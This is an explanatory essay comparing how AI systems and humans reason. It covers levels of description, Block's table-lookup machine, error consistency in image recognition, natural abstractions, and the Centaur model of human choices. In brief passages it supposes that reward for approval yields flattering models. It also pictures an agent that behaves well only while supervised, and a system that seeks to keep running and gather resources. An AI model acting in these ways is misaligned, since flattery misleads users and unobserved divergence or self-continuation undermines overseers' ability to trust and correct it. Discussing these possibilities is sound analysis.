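# Whether AI systems reason like humans

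## What it means for two systems to reason alike

AI systems hold conversations, write software, prove theorems, and play chess and Go better than any person. Researchers in cognitive science, philosophy and AI disagree about whether they do these things the way people do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that they do not. In an interview introduced by Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and adds that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. The essayist Andy Masley defends the claim in the title of *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), but says at the outset that this does not mean the models have minds like ours.

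Whether a system reasons and whether it reasons like a person are separate questions, because a system could reason well in a way that no human does. Two systems can also be alike in different respects: the answers they give, how they organise information, the steps they take, or the goals they pursue.

### How the systems are made

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a very large body of mostly human-written text through the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers don't program in rules of grammar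 or arithmetic. Whatever method the network uses to continue "17 × 24 =" results from these adjustments, and researchers have to discover it afterwards.

Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. On a mathematics problem, the score may depend only on the final answer. So while pretraining makes the model's output more like what people wrote, reinforcement learning favours any method that scores well.

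Some systems learn entirely by self-play, without human examples. The company DeepMind introduced one, AlphaZero, in 2017 for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero started with the rules of each game and random weights. It played against itself, searching ahead through possible continuations before every move, and the training adjusted the weights to predict which moves the search would favour and who would win. Since such a system sees no human games, any similarity between its play and a person's can't come from imitation.

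### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr held in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses (including how it encodes the inputs), and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a similar division, which *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) illustrates with a calculator. If the calculator's printing is faint, the explanation is physical. Explaining why it takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, when it adds large and small numbers equally fast, requires describing its method. Explaining why one key produces square roots requires saying that the calculator's symbols stand for numbers.

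A match at one level does not guarantee a match at the level below. Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, explains this with Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure and build it from the same basic operations. Dawson illustrates how large the difference between the two can be with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and used templates to turn the sentence into a reply, yet some users were hard to convince that no human was typing.

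### Three devices that multiply

Suppose three devices each take two whole numbers and print their product.

The table device stores the product of every pair of numbers up to some limit. Given 17 and 24, it looks up their product and prints 408.

To multiply 17 by 24, the adding device starts from zero and adds 17 repeatedly, getting 17, 34, 51 and so on, until it reaches 408 after 24 additions.

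The column device uses the school method. It multiplies 4 by 7 to get 28, writes 8 and carries 2. It then multiplies 4 by 1 and adds the 2 to get 6, so the first row is 68. For the second row, it multiplies 2 by 7 to get 14, writes 4 and carries 1, then multiplies 2 by 1 and adds the 1 to get 3. This makes 34, which it shifts one place to the left to give 340. It adds the two rows to get 408.

An observer who sees only the question and the answer cannot tell the devices apart, but one who also times them can, because changing the numbers affects each device's step count differently.

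| Device | What counts as a step | 17 × 24 | 24 × 17 | 1,738 × 2,416 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | one retrieval | 1 | 1 | 1, or no answer |
| Adding | one addition | 24 | 17 | 2,416 |
| Column | one single-digit product | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Swapping 17 and 24 saves the adding device seven additions, nearly a third of its time. The column device saves one carry, which is hardly noticeable, and the table device saves nothing. On the four-digit numbers, the adding device takes about a hundred times as long as before and the column device about four times as long. The table device is just as fast if its hardware can go straight to an entry, but its table needs a hundred million entries to cover all pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999. Comparing 17 × 11 with 17 × 99 is another good test. Both second numbers have two digits, so the column device computes four products each time, while the adding device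 goes from 11 additions to 99.

The pattern matters here, not the speed, since a fast adding device may well beat a slow column device on 17 × 24. Pylyshyn's *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984) makes this pattern into a criterion called "complexity equivalence", which two processes meet if the resources they use vary in the same way with the properties of the input. Pylyshyn regards this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. It is still a finer test than comparing only how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. Many methods of sorting a list of *n* items take a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*, yet they are not equivalent by Pylyshyn's criterion, because their steps respond differently to other properties of the list, such as how widely the items are spread.

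Mistakes are also evidence of which method a device uses. If the adding device adds one seventeen too few or too many, it prints 391 or 425. If the column device skips its first carry, it prints 388, which the adding device could not produce by miscounting seventeens. Two methods can still produce the same mistake, since a table device that reads the neighbouring entry, 17 × 25, also prints 425.

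Geary, Widaman and Little timed 100 people as they judged whether sums and products were correct. The times fitted a model in which people work through complex multiplications column by column and recall the single-digit products from memory. Human multiplication, then, combines the column method with a small table of memorized products. The definition of strong equivalence mentions basic operations because whether two systems take "the same steps" depends on what counts as a single step. An ordinary computer gets 408 through binary arithmetic and special-purpose operations that no schoolchild uses. The same kind of question arises about how a language model adds two numbers.

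Inferences from timing assume that time tracks steps, which is not always true. Pylyshyn points out that a delay in a computer may reflect how far a disk arm had to travel. A person could also imitate the delays of a quite different system. Pylyshyn gives the usual scientific defence, that a method can be trusted while it keeps agreeing with other methods. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues instead that such evidence cannot decide between models of human thought unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state, so psychologists need to study the brain alongside behaviour. This objection has less force for neural networks, since a researcher with access to one can record every internal state. Timing still needs care, though, because a standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether a sum is easy or hard, but varies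 in how much written reasoning it produces before the answer.

### A machine that converses from a table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that conversation alone, however searching, could not settle whether two systems reason alike without evidence from their response times or internal workings. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* challenged the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. That view grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

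Block's counterexample is the table device on a larger scale. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour. Programmers pick out the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always makes sense, and record them on tape. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence. The machine can converse sensibly on any subject for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

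Timing doesn't expose this machine either. The computer scientist Drew McDermott noticed that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that replied at a steady pace could be told apart from her by its timing. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes a remedy, which is to store with every reply when each character should appear.

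The obvious objection is that such a table would be too large to physically exist. Block estimates that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred, the table would need 10^1500 strings, whereas the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block's main reply is that the table does not have to exist, because his opponent has made a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. The opponent could add that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without an explosion in the resources it needs. Block answers that this puts a condition on the inner processing and so gives up the idea that only behaviour counts.

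This seems right as a reply to a definition, but it is much less help in assessing a real machine. No real machine could be Block's, so one that replies sensibly to an open-ended range of new questions has to work out many of its replies from something far smaller than a list of them. Similarly, a multiplication table for all pairs of thirty-digit numbers would need 10^60 entries, more than there are atoms in the Earth, so a device that gets such products right whenever anyone asks is calculating them. Behaviour can therefore rule out pure lookup, but it can't show which of the many compact procedures a machine is using, and it doesn't rule out a mixture of lookup and other methods. Block suggests one such mixture, a modest store of conversations plus some of ELIZA's tricks, which might do as well as an ordinary person who is bored with the test.

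Block's argument about the machine has critics. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner process. McDermott observes that the table might have been produced by automatically rewriting a computer model of a mind, in which case anyone who credits the model with thoughts should credit the table too. These objections concern whether the machine thinks and what would settle that. They don't affect the point about likeness, since Aunt Bertha doesn't make conversation by retrieving stored sentences. Block also says that if Martians behaved just as people do, and psychologists then found that they processed information quite differently, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason.

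### Performance and competence

Block's machine behaves like a person but works differently inside. Two systems can also share an ability and still behave differently. To handle such cases, linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, but their poor motor control hides it.

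Removing an obstacle can also confirm that two systems differ. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, which might be the only reason they don't speak it. So researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

Firestone proposes that comparisons of people and machines should place both under the same constraints where possible. Some image-recognition networks of the 2010s had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "meaningless pattern". They confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", which looked like proof that they saw nothing as people do. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Researchers can also give machines human limits. Elsayed and colleagues placed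 a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for image alterations that would make the networks call a cat a dog. The alterations that worked added doglike features, and people who glimpsed the altered pictures also said "dog".

Identical conditions are sometimes unfair, and the experimenter has to fit the task to the subject, as when rats work for water and adults for money. Some differences remain after every adjustment. Nine networks of that period performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, and Firestone could find no unfair constraint that explained this.

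Most people can't multiply 1,738 by 2,416 in their heads but can do it on paper, because they know the method but can't hold all the steps in working memory. Comparing a person who has paper with a language model that must answer at once, or a model that has a calculator with a person who doesn't, therefore largely measures the effect of the paper or the calculator. The choice of human also matters. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

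An AI system's successes need the same scrutiny as its failures. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified malignant skin cancers in photographs, but relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, which was less common in pictures of harmless growths. Its answers resembled a dermatologist's on those photographs, but there was no reason to expect that they still would on photographs taken another way.

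### Four kinds of likeness

"Reasons like a human" can thus mean at least four things, and a system may have any one of them without the others.

Two systems behave alike when they give the same answers to the same inputs, including the same wrong answers. The wrong answers are especially informative, because two accurate systems will agree on most questions simply by being right. Researchers use a measure called error consistency to allow for this. The three multiplying devices behave alike as long as the numbers are small enough for the table, but they have little else in common.

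Two systems are alike in representation when the same things have similar or different internal states in both. For example, the adding device and the column device could both store numbers as decimal digits. In both devices, 17 and 18 would then share a digit and 100 would be a round number, although the devices do quite different things with the digits.

Two systems are alike in procedure if they reach their answers by the same sequence of steps, though their answers can still differ. If two devices multiply 17 by 24 using the school column method, but one has 4 × 7 stored as 26, that device will follow the same steps as the other and print 406 instead of 408.

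Two systems have similar motivations if they pursue and avoid the same things, and carry this over to new situations in the same way. For example, two clerks might both multiply by the column method and always get the same answers, but one wants the accounts to be correct and the other wants the supervisor's approval. Their work is identical while the supervisor checks it, but may differ once the checks stop.

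## How different minds could be, and why they might converge

Two general arguments about whether AI will think like people don't depend on examining any particular system. The first is that there are so many ways to build a mind that an artificial one will probably be unlike ours. The second is that all these minds have to deal with the same world, so they will arrive at many of the same concepts.

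### The argument from variety

The philosopher Aaron Sloman published a paper in 1984 on "the structure of the space of possible minds". The cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that this space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, minds that could have evolved but didn't, extraterrestrial minds, and every AI that people could build. Sloman wanted researchers to stop dividing the world into things with minds and things without. In passages that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman points out that adults differ from infants, chimpanzees differ from mice, and identical computers differ when they run different programs. The space therefore has many boundaries, and "not two but many extremes".

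Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, warned in 2008 against generalizing about what AIs will do. He argued that humans all share one brain architecture, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much, and that they occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds. "AI" covers a vastly larger part, so he compared asking what AIs will do to asking what non-ducks will do. He added that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, since people and petunias at least share molecular machinery that has hardly changed in two billion years.

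Yudkowsky also notes that a trillion bits can specify up to 2^(10^12) different minds, a number with about 300 billion digits. Each of those minds is a chance for a claim about all of them to be false, or for a claim about at least one of them to be true. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

According to Yudkowsky, people who feel they know what any mind would do have usually imagined themselves in its place. This works well with other people. LessWrong's *Mind design space* lists traits we can assume a complete stranger has, such as anger, sadness, sight, hearing and a language. These traits come from the environment our ancestors evolved in, so we can't safely assume an AI has them.

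Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, maps things on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick is low on both. The region of high capacity for consciousness and very low human-likeness is empty, and Shanahan calls it the "void of inscrutability". It is empty, on Shanahan's account, because our concept of consciousness would not apply to a thing whose behaviour made no sense to us at all, not because of a discovery about which beings exist.

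Shanahan places language models at the edge of this void. They use language much as people do, but are otherwise more exotic than a bee or an octopus, which have bodies and share a biological history with us. A computer can pause for a week between two tokens without changing the model's answer, but a brain can't pause while a person is catching a ball. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, describes such systems as "very human-like on the surface" and "radically exotic" underneath. The 2025 paper covers early-2024 chat systems without tools or memory between conversations, and Shanahan admits that the map is philosophically problematic and serves a rhetorical purpose. One problem is that a single axis for human-likeness combines answers, representations, procedures and motives, which can vary separately.

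### What the size of the space leaves out

An AI could be likely to have a human-like mind even though human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds. The probability that training produces a human-like mind is the sum of the probabilities that it produces each particular human-like mind. This sum equals the human-like share of the space only if training is equally likely to produce every mind in it, which is not true of any real training process.

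A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and nearly all of them produce gibberish. Yet developers routinely find settings that produce fluent English by pretraining a network on English text. Training can therefore easily find settings that are extremely rare among all the possibilities, although fluent English alone does not show that a network uses a human-like procedure.

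The comparison with the petunia has a related weakness. Sharing a molecule with a plant is a physical similarity, and it doesn't guarantee any similarity in how the two process information. Language models can converse without the molecule, which petunias can't do even though they have it.

The size of the space of possible minds shows only that we can't infer that an AI will have some human trait merely because it is intelligent. Yudkowsky similarly concludes that we should resist generalising about all minds and should explain what a mind does by its particular makeup.

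A better version of the argument from variety is based on how minds come about. In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Animals had to survive in a dangerous physical world and reproduce, which favoured fear, status-seeking and alliances. Failing at almost any task could kill them, so they needed fairly even abilities. Language models first learn to imitate human text, then to collect rewards on particular kinds of problem, and developers increasingly select the versions that users like. Karpathy expects these pressures to produce flattery and uneven ability, though he grants that the human text complicates this account.

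The engineer Eric Drexler argues that much work on AI safety wrongly assumes any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. Natural selection acted on creatures that each had one viewpoint, carried out one sequence of actions, and had to survive to reproduce. AI systems did not evolve this way. A company can run a thousand copies of a model on parts of one project and delete them all when it ends, and the models' development need not have given them a drive to survive. Drexler accepts that people could build AI with animal-like drives, but denies that intelligence requires them. He considers even the standard theory of rational agents anthropomorphic, because its inventors meant it as an idealised model of human beings.

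This version doesn't depend on random picking, so the earlier objection doesn't apply. But a different history could still lead to a similar result. Continuing to run and gathering resources may be useful to a system with almost any long-term goal, so it could behave as if it had a survival instinct without having inherited one. The argument from a different history also applies mainly to motivation, and gives much less reason to expect an AI to divide the world into unfamiliar categories.

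### The argument from convergence

Sloman (2002), in *Can We Design a Mind*, argues that the space of possible designs for minds has an intelligible structure, and opposes the view that evolved minds are an unintelligible tangle of mechanisms that happen to work. Sloman also proposed studying the space of possible requirements, or "niches", together with the designs that meet them. Many designs can succeed in one niche, each with its own trade-offs, but two systems that face the same requirements still have some reason to be similar. Many AI systems share with people the requirement to predict the same world.

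The AI researcher John Wentworth developed this idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis. As *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) states it, the hypothesis has two parts:

- For most physical systems, the information relevant "far away" is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, meaning that far fewer numbers can express it. These short summaries are the high-level concepts that people typically use.
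- A wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same high-level concepts for reasoning about the world.

"Far away" can mean distant in space, in time or in some other sense. Wentworth's standard example is a gas. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each. But the air's effect on a distant object, or on its own state some time later, depends on hardly any of this. Collisions soon scramble the details, leaving only a few useful quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Any system that has to predict the gas from a distance would benefit from tracking those quantities, whether or not it is built like a brain.

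Different minds may also converge on everyday concepts. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of someone who has met several dogs and wants to keep what she has learned about dogs in general separate from the details of any one dog. Wentworth also regards how quickly people learn words as evidence. Babies need only a handful of examples of a new word, which would be impossible if they had to choose among all the conceivable ways of grouping things, so they must already have a short list of candidates.

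### What is proved and what is conjectured

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob observe the same two things, such as the detailed states of two well-separated portions of a gas. They assign the same probabilities to all possible observations, but explain the observations with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice's latent might be temperature, while Bob's might be something Alice has never considered. The theorem specifies when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could calculate hers.

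It uses two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for everything that one observation reveals about the other, so that the two are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent satisfies *redundancy* if each observation alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Measuring either portion of the gas gives the same temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion from those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

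The theorem is that if both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. A natural latent is sufficient because X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Alice's latent, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. A natural latent is also necessary because Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

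The theorem tolerates small errors. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch of flips. The two results usually agree unless the bias is close to one half. Someone who has seen the second batch has an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the first result.

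All this is much weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis. Suppose Bob's latent is a complete list of the molecules in one portion of the gas. Temperature is a function of that list, but Bob may never calculate it and so may have no concept of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell proved that two natural latents for the same observations are equivalent, so agents who both use natural latents can translate in both directions. They only conjecture that many kinds of mind will use natural latents. They expect this because a natural latent contains the least information that still explains the connection between the observations, so a system with limited capacity has an incentive to find it.

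Another open question is how often natural latents exist. Some pairs of observations have none, and the paper gives only an informal argument that one exists for the gas. A natural latent also need not be a short summary. Wentworth assumed from experience with physics that it would be, but later withdrew the claim. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. It formally proves several earlier results, but criticises the programme's progress and methods.

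### Whose purposes, senses and limits?

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob observe the same things and agree on how to divide them up, so convergence could fail where these assumptions don't hold. A person takes in light, sound and touch, while a text-only language model takes in tokens. Part of the dispute is whether the two are predicting the same world in the relevant sense.

Goals may also affect which concepts a mind finds useful. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), Martín Soto suggests to Wentworth that pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale patterns, and would be useless to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth replies that even this person would rely on the usual summary quantities to predict the particle's later position from earlier data about the gas, because almost no other information carries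 over from the earlier state to the later one. This seems right if enough time passes for collisions to scramble the details. Over shorter intervals, the particle's own earlier position and velocity matter much more.

This reply is harder to give for concepts outside physics. Commenters on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that people have nearly identical brains and still develop different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands imagine a third, which may not exist, and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this third island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators found the anthropologists' maps hard to understand. Both groups lived in the same physical world but used different tools to navigate it.

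Another commenter argues that a concept of trees could depend mostly on trees, but a concept of justice probably also depends on human social instincts, which came from a long and accidental evolutionary history. The commenter adds that when limited capacity forces a summary to omit useful information, what to omit depends on what the user values. Two systems with different goals, or just different amounts of memory, could therefore summarise the same facts differently.

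Wentworth agrees that needs affect which concepts a mind has, since a tribe on an equatorial island may never need a concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are discrete, meaning that none has another arbitrarily close to it. Two minds may have different collections of concepts, but if both have a concept of snow, it will be the same concept. This answers part of the objection from culture but weakens the hypothesis, because an AI could then reason largely with concepts that people lack. It also does little to show that minds would share a concept of justice, which might not be a natural abstraction. In a set of slides, Wentworth makes the claim only for "most human concepts".

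### Shared learning biases

Minds might also converge because they learn in similar ways. Any finite set of examples fits many rules. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit the rule 2*n*, which continues with 8, but they also fit 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3), which continues with 14. A learner's learning bias, or inductive bias, is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit equally well. If brains and artificial networks have similar biases, they should draw similar lessons from similar experience.

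The case for convergence is that brains and AI systems are both large networks of simple units, and both learn by adjusting connections, in large part to predict what comes next. Both also have limited resources, and there may be only a few efficient ways to do the job. Of all the settings that fit the data, network training tends to find those that still work when the weights change slightly. Some who hold this view add that exact wiring can't matter very much, because people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected still have recognisably human values.

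A critic can reply that two systems could learn from the same data with the same objective and still reason differently. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of prediction, also learns by predicting its next observation. It does this by combining the predictions of every computer program that could have generated the data, giving more weight to shorter programs. It would need unlimited computing power and would work nothing like a person. Real networks are less extreme, but they also differ from brains in their architecture, learning procedure and memory. A broad description of how a system learns therefore can't show whether it reasons like a person, and someone has to compare its concepts with human ones.

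Even perfect agreement about the world would leave motives open. Two generals can study the same accurate map and plan opposite campaigns.

### What each argument leads one to expect

If minds vary as freely as the simplest argument from variety assumes, artificial networks of different designs should differ from one another about as much as they differ from people, and their categories should not become more similar as their predictions improve. If the convergence argument is correct, their categories should become more similar as they get better at predicting the same things, and should match more closely for temperature and trees than for justice or land ownership.

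Karpathy's and Drexler's version of the argument instead suggests that an AI's motives will follow its training. Rewarding a model for users' approval should make it flatter them, and changing the reward should change this behaviour but leave most of its knowledge intact. An AI with familiar concepts and unfamiliar motives would fit both this argument and the convergence argument.

To compare learning biases, researchers can show people and networks the same few examples, chosen to fit several rules, and see how each continues them. If the biases are similar, both should usually choose the same rule, and should make the same mistakes when that rule is wrong.

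Most of these tests are hard to interpret for language models, which may simply have picked up human categories from human text. Networks that learn from photographs without captions avoid some of this problem, although people still chose what to photograph. Systems that learn through self-play, without any human games, avoid more of it.

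## Giving the same answers and making the same mistakes

Researchers who test whether two systems behave alike look especially closely at shared mistakes. If two pupils make the same odd mistakes in their homework, one probably copied from the other, or both learned from the same faulty notes.

### Measuring shared errors

The vision researchers Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced error consistency in 2020. It measures how far two systems err on the same items, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

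κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. For systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84% instead, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and they share 12 errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance. κ would be 1 if they missed the same 20 questions, and −0.25 if they had no errors in common.

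Two systems can score above zero without using similar methods, because some questions are harder for everyone. If both systems always get the easy half of a test right, and each gets 60% of the hard half right with unrelated errors, each is 80% accurate. They agree on all of the easy half and 52% of the hard half, or 76% overall, which gives κ = 0.25. It is therefore more useful to compare how well a model agrees with a person to how well two people agree with each other.

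A difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. If a model is right 95% of the time and a person 80%, κ can't exceed about 0.35, even if the person is wrong on every question the model gets wrong. If the model is always right and the person isn't, κ is zero.

Error consistency doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were. If two people are shown a cat, and one says "dog" and the other "bear", that still counts as agreement. A stricter measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the items both got wrong and measures how often they gave the same wrong answer, again corrected for chance.

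### Distorted photographs

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to people and 31 image-recognition networks as they sorted photographs into 16 categories. Clear photographs produce too few errors to compare, so the test used 14 kinds of distortion, including blur, low contrast and random noise, most of them at several strengths.

To compare distortions as different as blur and noise, Xu and colleagues graded each one by its effect on people's accuracy. They converted accuracy *a* into log odds, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), and divided the change from undistorted pictures by the spread of people's scores on those pictures. The undistorted pictures had average log odds of 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a spread of 0.28. A distortion that reduced people to 50% correct, where the log odds are 0, would score (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6. The distortions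 fell into four groups by difficulty, and the comparison left out the hardest group, where people were only guessing.

One person's errors predicted which pictures another person would get wrong better than almost any network's errors did, even under mild distortion. But when a mild distortion made a picture look like a particular other thing, people and networks often gave it the same wrong label.

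Under mild distortion, convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small pattern detectors, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. Vision transformers made the least human-like errors at this level of distortion, even though they were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures. Under severe distortion, vision transformers made the more human-like errors, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for heavy blur and noise.

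Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, were the most consistently human-like. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from language may lead these models to make the same confusions as people. But their training differed from that of the other networks in other ways too, and the study can't separate the effects of a network's design and its training. The human data are also limited, since only four people saw each distortion at each strength. None of the 31 networks is a current chat model, so the results may not hold for the systems people now use.

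### A model tuned on people's choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict people's choices. Unlike networks that learn to label photographs, it was rewarded for matching human mistakes. For the training data, the researchers rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, giving the instructions and then a record of each participant's choices and their results. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, in tasks such as gambling on slot machines, memorising letters, learning categories and picking the odd one out of three objects.

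Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They kept Llama's weights fixed, added 0.15% as many new ones, and trained the new weights to predict what each participant chose.

Centaur's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, averaged over choices, so lower is better. Giving each of two options a 50% probability scores 0.69. Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each training experiment, and the first row of the table gives its score on the other 10%. The remaining rows are for experiments that were not in its training data.

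| Test | Centaur | Llama without the tuning | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar experiment with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the person's choice, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models, each designed for one kind of task. Centaur did better than these models in all but one experiment. We can learn little about psychology from the poor score of 0.98 in the third row, because that model was designed for a different version of the task.

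The experiment with the new story is called the two-step task. In the usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets and asks an alien for treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. Suppose ship V, which usually goes to planet M, goes to planet S instead, and an alien there gives the player treasure. A player who just repeats choices that led to treasure will take V again, while one who thinks about how the ships work will switch to ship F, which usually goes to S. People vary in how much they rely on each strategy. The new story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets and kept the rules.

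In all these tests Centaur could see the person's earlier choices, which makes prediction easier, because someone who has pressed the same button ten times will probably press it again. In a harder test, Centaur played whole games with only its own choices as history. On a task with two slot machines it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. On the two-step task, its simulated players ranged from pure repeaters to pure planners, as human players do. In a game where participants had to guess another player's moves, Centaur guessed correctly 64% of the time against a human but only 35% against an artificial player, and the people in the original study were also worse at guessing the artificial player's moves.

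Musslick (2025) concludes that Centaur is not yet a reliable simulator of human participants. In this view, a simulator should reproduce the known effects across many tasks and keep working in new ones. The criticism concerns only Centaur's behaviour, because a simulator need not copy the mechanism behind what it predicts. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

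### Does predicting people mean thinking like them?

Centaur's behaviour can become very unlike a person's when the task changes. One experiment in Psych-101 measures digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat after seeing them once. Most adults can repeat about seven. Centaur predicted people's performance on this task better than the psychologists' model did. But when the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (2025) and his colleagues gave it longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. It also responded accurately within one millisecond when asked to, which no person could do.

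The digit result is partly due to unequal conditions. Centaur receives the list as text and can refer back to it, and people with the written list in front of them could also repeat 256 digits. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has given human participants the text versions of the experiments that Centaur gets. Still, Centaur is supposed to predict what people do in the original experiment, where they forget digits.

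Orr and colleagues object, more basically, that Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think. They describe it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". A theory of the mind should rule some things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall an event more easily the longer ago it happened. Centaur could learn to predict either pattern if the training data contained it, so its success doesn't explain why people behave as they do.

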